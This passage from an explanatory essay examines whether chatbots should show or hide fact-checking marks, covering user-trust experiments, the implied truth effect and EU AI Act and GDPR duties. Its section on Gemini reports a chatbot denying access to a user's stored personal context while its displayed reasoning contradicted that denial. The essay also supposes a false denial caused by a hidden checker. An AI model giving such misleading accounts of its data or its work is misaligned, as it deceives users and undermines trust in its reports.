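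These marks came from an unusually accurate checker, which marked 96.5% of sentences correctly. In a final round, Kamei and colleagues deliberately put wrong marks on half the AI answers. Participants got 78.6% of the questions right with the wrong marks and 90.0% with the normal ones. The wrong marks seem to have cancelled the benefit of marking, since 78.6% is about the same as the score without marks. But the two halves used different questions, which may explain part of the gap.

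Larger experiments have measured people's opinions of an answer instead of what they learned from it. Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer about caring for a plant, solving a physics problem or taking a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, and most carried a confidence mark, sources or both. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 on average and those marked low-confidence at 3.62.

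Participants were not much better at noticing actual errors. They rated correct answers 3.78 and incorrect ones 3.63, although the incorrect answer about the drug recommended a starting dose five times too high. Once they learned whether the answer was right, the type of mark no longer affected their trust. Trust fell most after a wrong answer marked as high-confidence. The researchers assigned high- and low-confidence marks regardless of whether an answer was right, so the experiment can't show how much accurate marks would help.

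In Li and Aral's experiment, 4,927 American adults rated search answers on subjects such as vaccines, inflation and gun control. Highlighting the model's uncertainty lowered trust. The drop was larger when participants saw only orange marks for low confidence than when they also saw green marks for high confidence. No version had only green marks, so the experiment doesn't show whether green marks alone lower trust. People who saw highlighting also clicked on fewer links and spent less time on the answers, although a warning should make people check more carefully. They had no quiz to pass, which may explain why they looked less closely than Kamei and colleagues' participants.

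Links to sources raised trust about as much when they were broken or invented as when they were real. This is a strong reason to check citations before showing them, because many users won't check them themselves. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, also found that showing sources raised trust more than other kinds of explanation did, but only for factual or technical questions.

Other results favour visible marks. In two experiments with 208 participants, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025), in *Highlight All the Phrases*, found that people preferred and trusted a design that coloured every phrase by how factual it seemed, and found answers easier to check with the colours than without them. Li and Aral's result may differ because of the design or the subjects of the questions, but no experiment has tested both designs under the same conditions.

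*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) offers the most direct comparison of hiding doubtful content and showing it. The study tested four treatments of an answer with doubtful parts: highlighting those parts, highlighting the reliable parts, removing the doubtful parts, or making them vaguer. Each of the 148 participants completed four tasks. People trusted the answers more when doubtful parts were removed or made vaguer than when highlighting was used, and the answers didn't seem worse to them.

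A hidden check does much the same thing, so this result suggests that users would like its answers. It doesn't show that they would be right to trust them, because users who can't see what a checker removed will also trust one that removes the wrong things.

### What an unmarked sentence implies

Warnings can also change how people read sentences without one. In 2020, the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported experiments showing that when some false news headlines carried a warning, people judged the false headlines without one to be more accurate than they otherwise would have. They called this the implied truth effect. It disappeared when some true headlines were marked "verified", because a headline with no mark then looked unchecked instead of approved.

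*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) examined a similar risk, that labels on AI-generated images might make people more likely to believe false posts with unlabeled, human-made images. Participants kept relying on the labels even when some were wrong. About 76% of those who saw the labels wanted them on real social media.

A nurse who doesn't know about the check can't take a missing warning as a sign that a sentence passed. If the company announces the check but never shows a verdict, every sentence is unmarked, and the nurse may assume that they all passed.

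That assumption would be partly right, since deleting flagged claims lowers the share of invented facts, but it would be wrong for any text the checker skipped, such as advice, an ambiguous sentence or an answer written without supplied evidence. Skipped text looks the same on the screen as text that passed. A company that announces a check should also explain what the check leaves out, and mark a whole answer as unchecked when there was no evidence to check it against.

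### When Gemini denied remembering a user

Hiding a correction is easier to defend than hiding the use of someone's personal data. In late 2025, a developer asked Gemini a basic technical question, and the answer mentioned that the developer had used a tool called Alembic. *Developer Discovers Google Gemini Accessing Personal Context Data*, a summary of the account by JakaJancar, reports that Gemini first denied having access to personal information. When the developer opened "Show thinking", the model's displayed reasoning contradicted the denial.

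A copy of the Hacker News discussion on frontpage quotes one line of this reasoning: "I cannot divulge the source of my knowledge or confirm/deny its existence." The developer's post accused Gemini of a cover-up, but JakaJancar clarified in the discussion that the accusation referred to Gemini in that conversation, not Google.

Commenters suggested innocent explanations. Google may have told the model not to mention an internal label, "user_context", and the model may have applied that rule to the memory too. Google might also want the chatbot to be tactful, since someone else could be reading the screen. Another commenter extracted what looked like Gemini's stored notes, in which a request to forget something seemed to add a note instead of deleting the information, though the model may have invented some of that text.

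The displayed reasoning is also weak evidence of why Gemini answered as it did. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes what developers see as a summary of the model's reasoning, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what produced the answer. But the contradiction doesn't depend on the displayed reasoning, because Gemini mentioned a fact from the user's past and then denied having access to such facts. A single conversation can't show how often this happens.

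Google had publicly described Gemini's memory, but the developer learned about it only when one of the chatbot's replies happened to reveal it. A help page is therefore not enough when a feature uses personal data. The icons in AI Mode are better because they appear beside the sentence based on that data.

A chatbot with a hidden check could give a false denial even if it was never told to conceal anything. Suppose the nurse asks, "Did you assume I have children?" If a separate checker changed the draft, the conversation history may contain only the corrected reply. The model would read "Since you work nights" and answer no. To answer truthfully, it would need access to the checker's edits, or an instruction to say that another system may have changed its wording.

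### What the law requires

The European Union's main transparency duties for chatbots are in Article 50 of the AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. They concern what people interact with or see, and barely cover a check inside the system.

| Duty under Article 50 | Effect on a hidden check |
|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | Covers the chatbot, not the steps behind each answer |
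| Mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect | Applies to the final answer, but doesn't require a record of edits |
| Tell people when a system recognises their emotions or sorts them by biometric traits | Doesn't apply to a check that reads only text, because the Act limits these terms to biometric data |
| Label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest | An automatic check probably can't replace the human review that exempts such text |

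The timetable has changed only for the duty to mark generated content. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to comply. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to bring that deadline forward to 2 December 2026.

The third duty does not cover a probe that estimates the nurse's gender from a text conversation, though it could cover a system that estimated gender from the nurse's face.

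Other parts of the Act add little for users. Developers of general-purpose models must give documentation to regulators on request and to companies that build on their models, but not to the public. The Act also bans deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. This ban clearly doesn't cover a check that removes invented trials, but it might cover one that secretly deleted safety warnings about a company's products if people were hurt as a result.

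The GDPR requires a company to tell people why it uses their personal data and what kinds of organisations receive it. If a checker reads the nurse's stored memories or sends the draft to an outside verifier, the privacy notice has to cover this, at least in general terms. The company doesn't have to show a verdict beside each answer, though the nurse could request any verdicts stored under their account.

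The GDPR also requires companies to handle personal data fairly and transparently. A chatbot that uses a stored fact and then denies having it seems to conflict with that rule, even if the privacy notice accurately describes the chatbot's memory.
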